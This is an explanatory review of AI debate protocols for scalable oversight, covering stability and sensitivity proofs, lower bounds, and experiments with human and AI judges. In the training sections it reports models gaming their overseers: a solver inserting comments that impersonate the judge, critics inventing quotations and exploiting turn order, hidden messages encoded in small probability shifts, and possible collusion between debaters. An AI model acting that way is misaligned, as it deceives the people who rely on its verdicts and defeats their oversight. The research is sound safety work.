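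The proof also doesn't provide a way to train Bob. It shows that a good enough Bob exists by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces him.

### Why a correct argument can lose

Now suppose that Alice is honest and all 100 of her sub-claims are true. A dishonest Bob can give the same probabilities as before. He says that the conclusion is false, and he is wrong by only 0.01 about each sub-claim. Alice can't get him penalized much for such small errors, so her correct argument does badly too.

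To rule this out, the protocol requires the split to be stable. Suppose that, under Bob's probabilities, each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of differing from the truth. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion then has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. In the example, ε is 0.01 and Bob can be completely wrong about the conclusion, so ρ is 100.

With ρ = 4, Bob can't hide a lie in errors that small. If his probability for the conclusion is off by 0.8, either his probabilities contradict one another or at least one other is off by at least 0.2. If he remains consistent, the largest error is at least 0.05 at the next level and at least 0.0125 at the one after that. The rewards grow by a factor of four at each level to compensate, so an honest Alice who follows the largest error gains more by exposing it than she lost on the way.

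Stability protects Alice only when she is honest. When she defends a false conclusion with an unstable argument, a good Bob can still beat her, as he did in the first example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. A company that wrongly assumed its AI's arguments were stable would lose correct answers, but it would not start rewarding false ones.

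Alice needs to find only one stable argument for her conclusion, even if many unstable ones exist. Suppose she wants to show that a huge number is prime. She could divide the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor, but a single false claim would ruin this argument. She could instead cite the results of a standard primality test, which she can run in many different ways. If the number were not prime, at least three quarters of the possible runs would show it, so a few random runs would very likely expose a false claim.

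Code review is a less tidy example. Finding a bug by reading code is hard, but saying where bugs are likely and asking for more tests there is much easier. Alice can satisfy an uncertain Bob by providing enough tests that her case doesn't depend on any one of them.

She also has to know the answer to every sub-claim she uses, so the protocol doesn't help a model that is right about a conclusion for reasons it can't turn into claims it can answer.

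The theory gives developers one way to detect failed training. If the debaters can't find stable arguments made of claims they can answer, Alice's average reward should fall below a level that developers can calculate in advance. But a high reward is reassuring only if Bob plays well, since a dishonest Alice could also get a high reward against a weak Bob.

The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem did not follow. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and joined the original authors for the revised version of July 2026. They then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol.

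### Attacking an argument for being too sensitive

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li and colleagues describe a protocol in which Alice defends a claim and Bob can object to how her argument depends on its parts. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Her answers must support the claim under a rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote. If Bob can show that the argument is more sensitive to errors than the rules allow, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and Alice must defend her answer to it in the same way. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the last sub-claim, and Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

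Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a topic support a certain statistical assumption, when at most 49 do. If she says that 66 of them (two thirds) support it, she is wrong about at least 17 of those 66. Each time Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 1/4, of finding an error. After 16 such checks, the chance that he has found none is below 1%.

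If she makes the more modest claim that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, she is much harder to refute, because just one of her answers has to be false. A random check of one of those 50 papers finds the false answer one time in 50, and Bob may have to check all 50 to be sure of catching her.

The sensitivity ρ measures this difference. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that all the sub-claims can have under these conditions. Complexity theorists call it fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the ρ in the stability condition.

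Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her false answers would overturn it, so the weights of those answers add up to at least 1. Bob therefore picks a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

With 66 supporting papers, overturning the vote takes 17 errors, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 4. With 50 supporting papers, a single error is enough, so each paper needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50.

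If the argument has q steps that must all be true, a single error overturns it. Every step then needs a weight of 1, so ρ = q, and Bob does no better than he would by picking a step at random.

These differences multiply when sub-claims have sub-claims of their own. Over d levels, Bob's chance of reaching an error that a person can recognize is at least 1 in ρᵈ, while checking everything requires examining qᵈ sub-claims at the bottom level. The table compares three arguments in which each claim splits into q = 99 sub-claims, over d = 3 levels.

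| Structure at every level | ρ | ρ³ | q³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 66 of 99 said to be true | about 4 | 64 | 970,299 |
| Majority vote, 50 of 99 said to be true | 50 | 125,000 | 970,299 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 970,299 | 970,299 |

In the first row, repeating the debate 300 times would catch a false claim more than 99% of the time, but debate saves nothing in the last row.

A company using the protocol would have to choose the highest ρ it accepts. A higher limit would let Alice use more delicate arguments, but checking them would take more debates. With three levels, raising the limit from 4 to 10 would multiply the number of debates by about 16.

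The obfuscated argument with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100, so it fails at once under any reasonable limit. Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together; he doesn't need to know which step is false, or even that the conclusion is false. Unlike a test of the debaters' honesty, the protocol can therefore catch a mistake that both of them sincerely believe, as long as people can recognize the error once the debate reaches it.

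### Stronger guarantees

The 2025 guarantee covers the average over many questions. If training finds the kind of equilibrium the proof describes, Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly. The rewards might still favor a wrong answer on a particular question, which would be a serious weakness if a wrong answer to that question were dangerous. The 2026 guarantee covers the worst case for each question separately. Alice always wins if she is right and has a sufficiently stable argument. If she is wrong, she loses at least one debate in ρᵈ on average, whatever strategy she uses.

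The protocols also differ in how each debater's strategy depends on the other's. The 2025 result describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best reply to it. Bob may be able to beat the current version of Alice but lose to a later one, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers train Bob several times for each time they train Alice.

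In the 2026 protocol, honest play is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable. Bob follows a fixed procedure, so he doesn't have to find a new reply whenever Alice changes her strategy.

### A limit on better protocols

Li and colleagues proved that no debate protocol can handle arguments in which every step matters if it treats human judgment as a black box. In such a protocol, the debaters and the judge can ask what a person would say about a question but can't examine how the person reaches the answer.

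The proof favors the judge by assuming that an honest Bob helps, and that together they can see Alice's entire tree of sub-claims and ask m questions about it. Li and colleagues show that for any case in which all of Alice's answers are right, there is another in which a few answers at the bottom of the tree are different, the conclusion is false, and the judge and Bob have a chance of at most m/ρᵈ of asking about any of the changed answers. Unless they ask about one, they cannot tell the two cases apart.

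To be right 99% of the time in both situations, they need at least 0.98 × ρᵈ questions. With three levels, that is 63 questions for ρ = 4 and about 951,000 if all 99 sub-claims must be true at every level. The new protocol needs about as many, so it is close to the best possible for any given tree. The count includes the questions Bob answers by predicting what a person would say, so using few real human verdicts doesn't lower this minimum.

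The limit applies to one tree of sub-claims at a time and assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different. Alice might find another argument for the same conclusion with a lower ρ. A protocol might also escape the limit by using something other than black-box answers. Single-prover proofs in complexity theory use the code of the computation they check, but Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgment. They leave open whether weaker access would help, or whether Bob could make more use of his own problem-solving ability.

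Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) reached a similar condition without a second debater in *How to Avoid Debate*. They worried that debate requires two AI systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. In their protocol, a single AI system proves to a judge that a computation is correct, and the judge spot-checks the human verdicts that the computation used. This works if a small share of wrong verdicts would not change the result. They cited an earlier proof that no such method can work for every computation, because a result that depends on every verdict would force the judge to check them all.

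Their protocol requires the whole computation to be laid out at the start, while Alice can develop her argument during the debate. Still, the similarity suggests that much of the protection comes from requiring robust arguments, and less from having an opponent. In the October protocol, Bob does not use any special insight into Alice's mistakes.

### Correct arguments that depend on every step

In theory, the new protocols solve half of the problem that Barnes and Christiano raised, because a debater no longer benefits from a false argument just because nobody can find the flaw. A correct argument can also win with reasonable effort if it can tolerate some errors. But a correct argument that needs every step to be right still loses, and the lower bound suggests that fixing this will require a different way of using human judgment.

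Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the first of the two protocols in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post on a research forum. Beth Barnes replied that she was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. The October protocol gives stronger guarantees but covers the same class of questions, so her reservation also applies to it.

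How much this matters depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust any argument that combines many imprecise human judgments and would collapse if one of them were wrong. They suggest that it might be possible to separate mathematical claims from scientific ones. Mathematical claims often depend on every step of an argument, but a computer can check a formal proof. Scientific claims usually rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence, which makes them suitable for the new protocols.

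Alignment research could fall between the two. The earlier example, a 100-step argument that a new training method will keep an AI system's successor honest, is too informal for a computer to check and too fragile for either protocol. Its author could try to replace it with 99 separate tests of the successor and claim that the successor passed most of them. Debate could check that claim with little effort, but the step from "it passed most of the tests" to "it will remain honest" would become part of the rule for combining the sub-claims. People have to accept that rule before the debate begins, and Bob's random checks don't test it.

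Repetition does not easily make an argument robust either. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. That protects against a careless rater. But if five people judge each of 100 necessary steps, three wrong answers out of 500 are still enough to overturn the conclusion if they concern the same step.

The remaining gap resembles the alignment tax that Leike accepted when he proposed throwing out work that nobody could verify. The new protocols at least give a company a precise rule for what to throw out and give the AI a reason to look for an argument that the company can keep. But they fall short of Google DeepMind's goal of accurate feedback on everything an AI system produces.

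### Mistaken judges and debaters that have to learn

The October protocol treats the person's final verdict as the truth. If judges made random mistakes on 1% of sub-claims, an honest Alice would lose about three of 300 debates. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a dishonest Alice might lose only seven or eight. A company could no longer reject a claim after one loss and would need more debates to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one. Systematic mistakes would be worse, because Alice could learn to build her arguments from claims that people misjudge.

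Bad verdicts may do even more damage during training. Most of the theory assumes debaters that already know how the judge decides, whereas *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) examines debaters that have to learn this one verdict at a time. In one of its examples, debaters working together give fewer than nine wrong answers on average if the judge never errs, no matter how many questions they face. If the judge makes an average of 100 errors, they give at least 150 wrong answers on average. For some harder problems, the number of wrong answers grows in proportion to the judge's errors multiplied by the number of mistakes the debaters would make while learning from a perfect judge. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the learner's error rate can eventually fall to that of the feedback. The paper's examples are artificial, and nobody knows how closely real debates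 resemble them.

Many different arguments can support the same true conclusion, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, so a debater has some freedom even when the verdict is correct. For example, a debater that has to show that a bridge is unsafe could choose evidence that also suggests the owners neglected its maintenance, although nobody asked about the cause. It would win the debate honestly while also influencing what people believed about the owners.

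In the 2023 protocol, for example, Alice states a probability at every step and small inaccuracies go unpunished. She can shift each probability up or down slightly to send the judge a hidden message. No single shift is large enough for Bob to win by objecting, but over enough steps the message gets through. Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge the average over a run of recent steps. With a run of 100 steps, he could detect a steady shift one tenth as large as he could before. This requires more effort from the judge and addresses only this tactic.

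*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* also questions whether debaters should be opponents. It describes a set of questions on which two debaters can get half the answers wrong if each tries to minimize its own avoidable losses, but at most one wrong if they cooperate. The paper suggests that training with cooperating systems deserves more study. Replacing debate with cooperation would be risky, however, because two misaligned systems could also cooperate to mislead the judge.

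## Experiments on whether debate helps a weaker judge

The proofs behind the new protocols assume capable debaters and a judge who follows the rules. Experiments test how real debaters and judges perform. Most use questions whose correct answers are known, have two debaters argue for opposing answers, and measure how often the judge picks the right one. The experimenters compare this with the judge's accuracy without help or under consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong.

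### Judges who could not read the text

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found no significant benefit from debates of one or two turns. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported better results from longer debates between people. The debaters could read the story, but the human judges saw only the passages the debaters quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the mistakes in consultancies to the consultant withholding the relevant evidence. Debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

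Khan and colleagues (2024) succeeded with AI debaters on the same kind of task. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate, and AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found the same when the debaters learned by debating copies of themselves. Training consultants to persuade did not make judges more accurate.

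### Judges who were only weaker

Google DeepMind's 2024 study, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, added questions in mathematics, coding and logic. The judge could see the whole question but was a weaker model than the debaters. Debate still led to more accurate judgments than consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But it offered little benefit over letting the judge answer alone, and it could reduce accuracy if the judge was either much weaker than the debaters or the same model.

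These results are compatible with those of Khan and colleagues. A judge who hasn't read a story can only guess why a character left home, and a single quotation may settle the question. A weaker judge who can see a whole math problem has some chance of solving it unaided. The debaters help only if the judge can tell their sound steps from their unsound ones, an ability a weaker judge lacks. Even on QuALITY, debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so part of Khan and colleagues' gain probably came from finding evidence rather than checking arguments.

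*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, looked more closely at judges who can see everything. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the first model defended its own solution.

Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. The score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, and most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong ones. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge often summarized the critic's opinion instead of checking the solution itself. In one of these pairings, among the correct verdicts that were reviewed, the judge had done its own checking in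 67–82% of those reached without a critic and only 16–31% of those reached with one.

Later rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single critique, similar to those OpenAI's critic models write. The critic could also agree with the solution. In a forum discussion of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge*, the researchers conceded that their form of debate was not adversarial.

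### People and AI models judging the same debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges directly. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it merely funded research into them before losing interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words.

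The five human experiments had 507 participants in all. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a false general belief, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In the basic experiment, participants chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

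The gain from debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. Participants started almost nine points below the 50% accuracy they could expect from tossing a coin, and finished less than eight points above it.

Across the basic debates and those that preceded a group discussion, judges were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. A developer could train only on confident verdicts, as Anthropic's 2025 list suggested, but here that would mean discarding almost three quarters of all verdicts. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

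AI judges had mixed results:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the AI judges in the table, only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models probably knew the facts already, so debate could add little. The researchers therefore also told models to adopt a true or false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 held its assigned belief more firmly after the debate, and when that belief was false, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50% to 60%, and GPT-4o also improved significantly.

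The paper's title is therefore too sweeping. The instructions may also have confused the models by telling them to answer from an assigned viewpoint but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and climate change and found instead that AI judges playing human personas were more accurate than the human judges.

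### What happens as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as the overseer becomes weaker relative to the system it oversees. They used Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players; a player rated 400 points higher should win about 10 games out of 11. They took each model's general ability from a public chatbot ranking, then rated the model separately as an overseer and as the system trying to defeat oversight.

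In the debate experiments by Engels and colleagues, the judge was the overseer. More capable models were better judges, but they did not win more often as debaters. The researchers had expected the debaters' result, since any gain in persuasiveness helps both sides. They found the results promising because an overseer might then stay effective against very persuasive systems.

They then estimated how well trusted models could oversee a model 400 points more capable, using intermediate models as steps if that helped. The success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about deception), 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for preventing a simulated escape. Debate's lead seems to come mostly from chance, since a judge who tosses a coin succeeds in half of all debates, while random play almost never wins the other games. By this estimate, debate at that gap improves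 on chance by less than two percentage points.

The estimate depends on trends from short debates, and the main debates were about common misconceptions. The researchers also assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other instead of cooperating to fool the judge.

### Training models on the verdicts

Most of these experiments tested only whether debate improves the judge's verdicts. Training on those verdicts also rewards models for exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

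In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics to play both the proposer, which writes a solution, and the critic. With a much weaker judge, the proposer became more accurate than it did without a critic, though less accurate than when the researchers rewarded it using the known answers. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. When it had two turns, it would call a solution correct in the first and attack it in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, yet the proposer kept improving. The main results came from one run per method.

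In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a larger experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). It trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on harder mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The model wrote a solution in the role of Alice and criticized it in the role of Bob. The judge then voted eight times. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

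Without Bob, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, although her reward kept rising. She had learned to insert comments pretending to be the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and Alice's peak without Bob. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

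Debate did not make Bob honest. In early runs he wrote ever longer critiques, which the judge favored, and he won on almost every problem. The researchers had to limit him to 150 words or fewer, which also restricts how well he can explain a subtle mistake. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules constrain them. One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely conceded anything. With a weaker judge, he invented quotations from Alice's work. Letting Alice respond to his critique helped that judge, although she too resorted to capital letters and accusations.

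Results conflict on whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, critics that did not learn were no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), however, found that an unoptimized critic helped about as much as an optimized one. Arcadia only simulated training, by generating 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and favoring the solutions and critiques that did best with the judge. This may explain the difference, because long training could give the solver time to learn a fixed critic's habits, while selecting the best of a few dozen attempts does not.

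Large-scale training in mathematics already uses something similar. Shao and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained one model to write proofs and another to grade them and list their flaws. A further model checked whether those flaws were real. Li and colleagues call this debate-like, and it does use criticism of a criticism to train a model. However, the grader learned to match scores from human experts, not to defeat the prover, and no judge had to choose between two opponents. The work shows that checking critiques is practical at scale in a field where experts can mark examples, but it doesn't test whether competition makes honesty the winning strategy.

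### Standing in for a superhuman debater

Google DeepMind has acknowledged that hiding a text from the judge does not weaken the judge's reasoning. A person supervising a superhuman researcher might have every document and still be unable to follow how the evidence fits together.

A weaker AI judge reasons less well, but it may also fail in ways that people would not. A person would probably notice that Alice was pretending to be the judge, and might wonder why a critic was writing in capital letters. Some models may also judge badly because they were trained to answer questions, not to weigh opposing arguments. Experiments with AI judges may therefore understate how well debate would work with people. They can also overstate it, since part of the benefit in Kenton and colleagues' experiment came from preventing tricks that might never have worked on a person.

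Carro and colleagues used real people who lacked specialist knowledge but could understand the arguments, and the questions did not require long chains of reasoning. Kenton and colleagues caution that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training, so a person supervising a superhuman system might face quite different failures. This setup is more realistic if companies use each generation of AI to judge the next.

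### Could these experiments reveal an obfuscated argument?

An experiment can reveal an obfuscated argument only if it includes false answers with long supporting arguments. The researchers also have to establish why the honest debater lost, because the judge might just have misunderstood a good objection.

| Experiment | Could it reveal an obfuscated argument? |
|---|---|
| Michael, Khan and Arnesen's hidden-text studies | Unlikely, because an honest debater can often quote the story |
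| Google DeepMind's 2024 study | Possibly on mathematics and logic, but its main measure was the judge's accuracy |
| Carro and colleagues | Very unlikely, because the debates were short and about single facts |
| Engels and colleagues | Very unlikely in the main test, for the same reason |
| Elasky and colleagues | Partly, but a critic can refute a program with an input on which it fails, without finding the faulty line |
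| Wells and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues (2026); Arcadia | Yes in principle, but they did not separate flaws the critic couldn't find from flaws the judge didn't accept |

None of these researchers set out to produce obfuscated arguments, and Barnes and Christiano's debates about physics remain the most direct observation of them. Anthropic (2023) described a design that might have exposed the problem in another way, by having the judge weigh the entire argument instead of following one disputed point. Anthropic expected this design to be less brittle, but also expected that some questions would take enormous resources to resolve and that others would perhaps be impossible.

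In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol designed to withstand obfuscated arguments, whose flaws nobody can locate. They trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model on QuALITY questions and used larger models to check the final sub-claims. The debaters settled into uninformative play or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach, and argue that small scale is not the whole explanation. But even before training, their estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so a model this small is a poor test of the protocol. They also didn't plant any obfuscated arguments in the debates.

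The most suggestive evidence comes from a side experiment by Kenton and colleagues. When they trained Bob on a fixed set of Alice's solutions using the correct answers, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. But when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. Bob may instead have sometimes solved the problem himself, got a different answer and known that Alice was wrong without knowing where. Checking whether his failed critiques identified her mistake would help distinguish these explanations.
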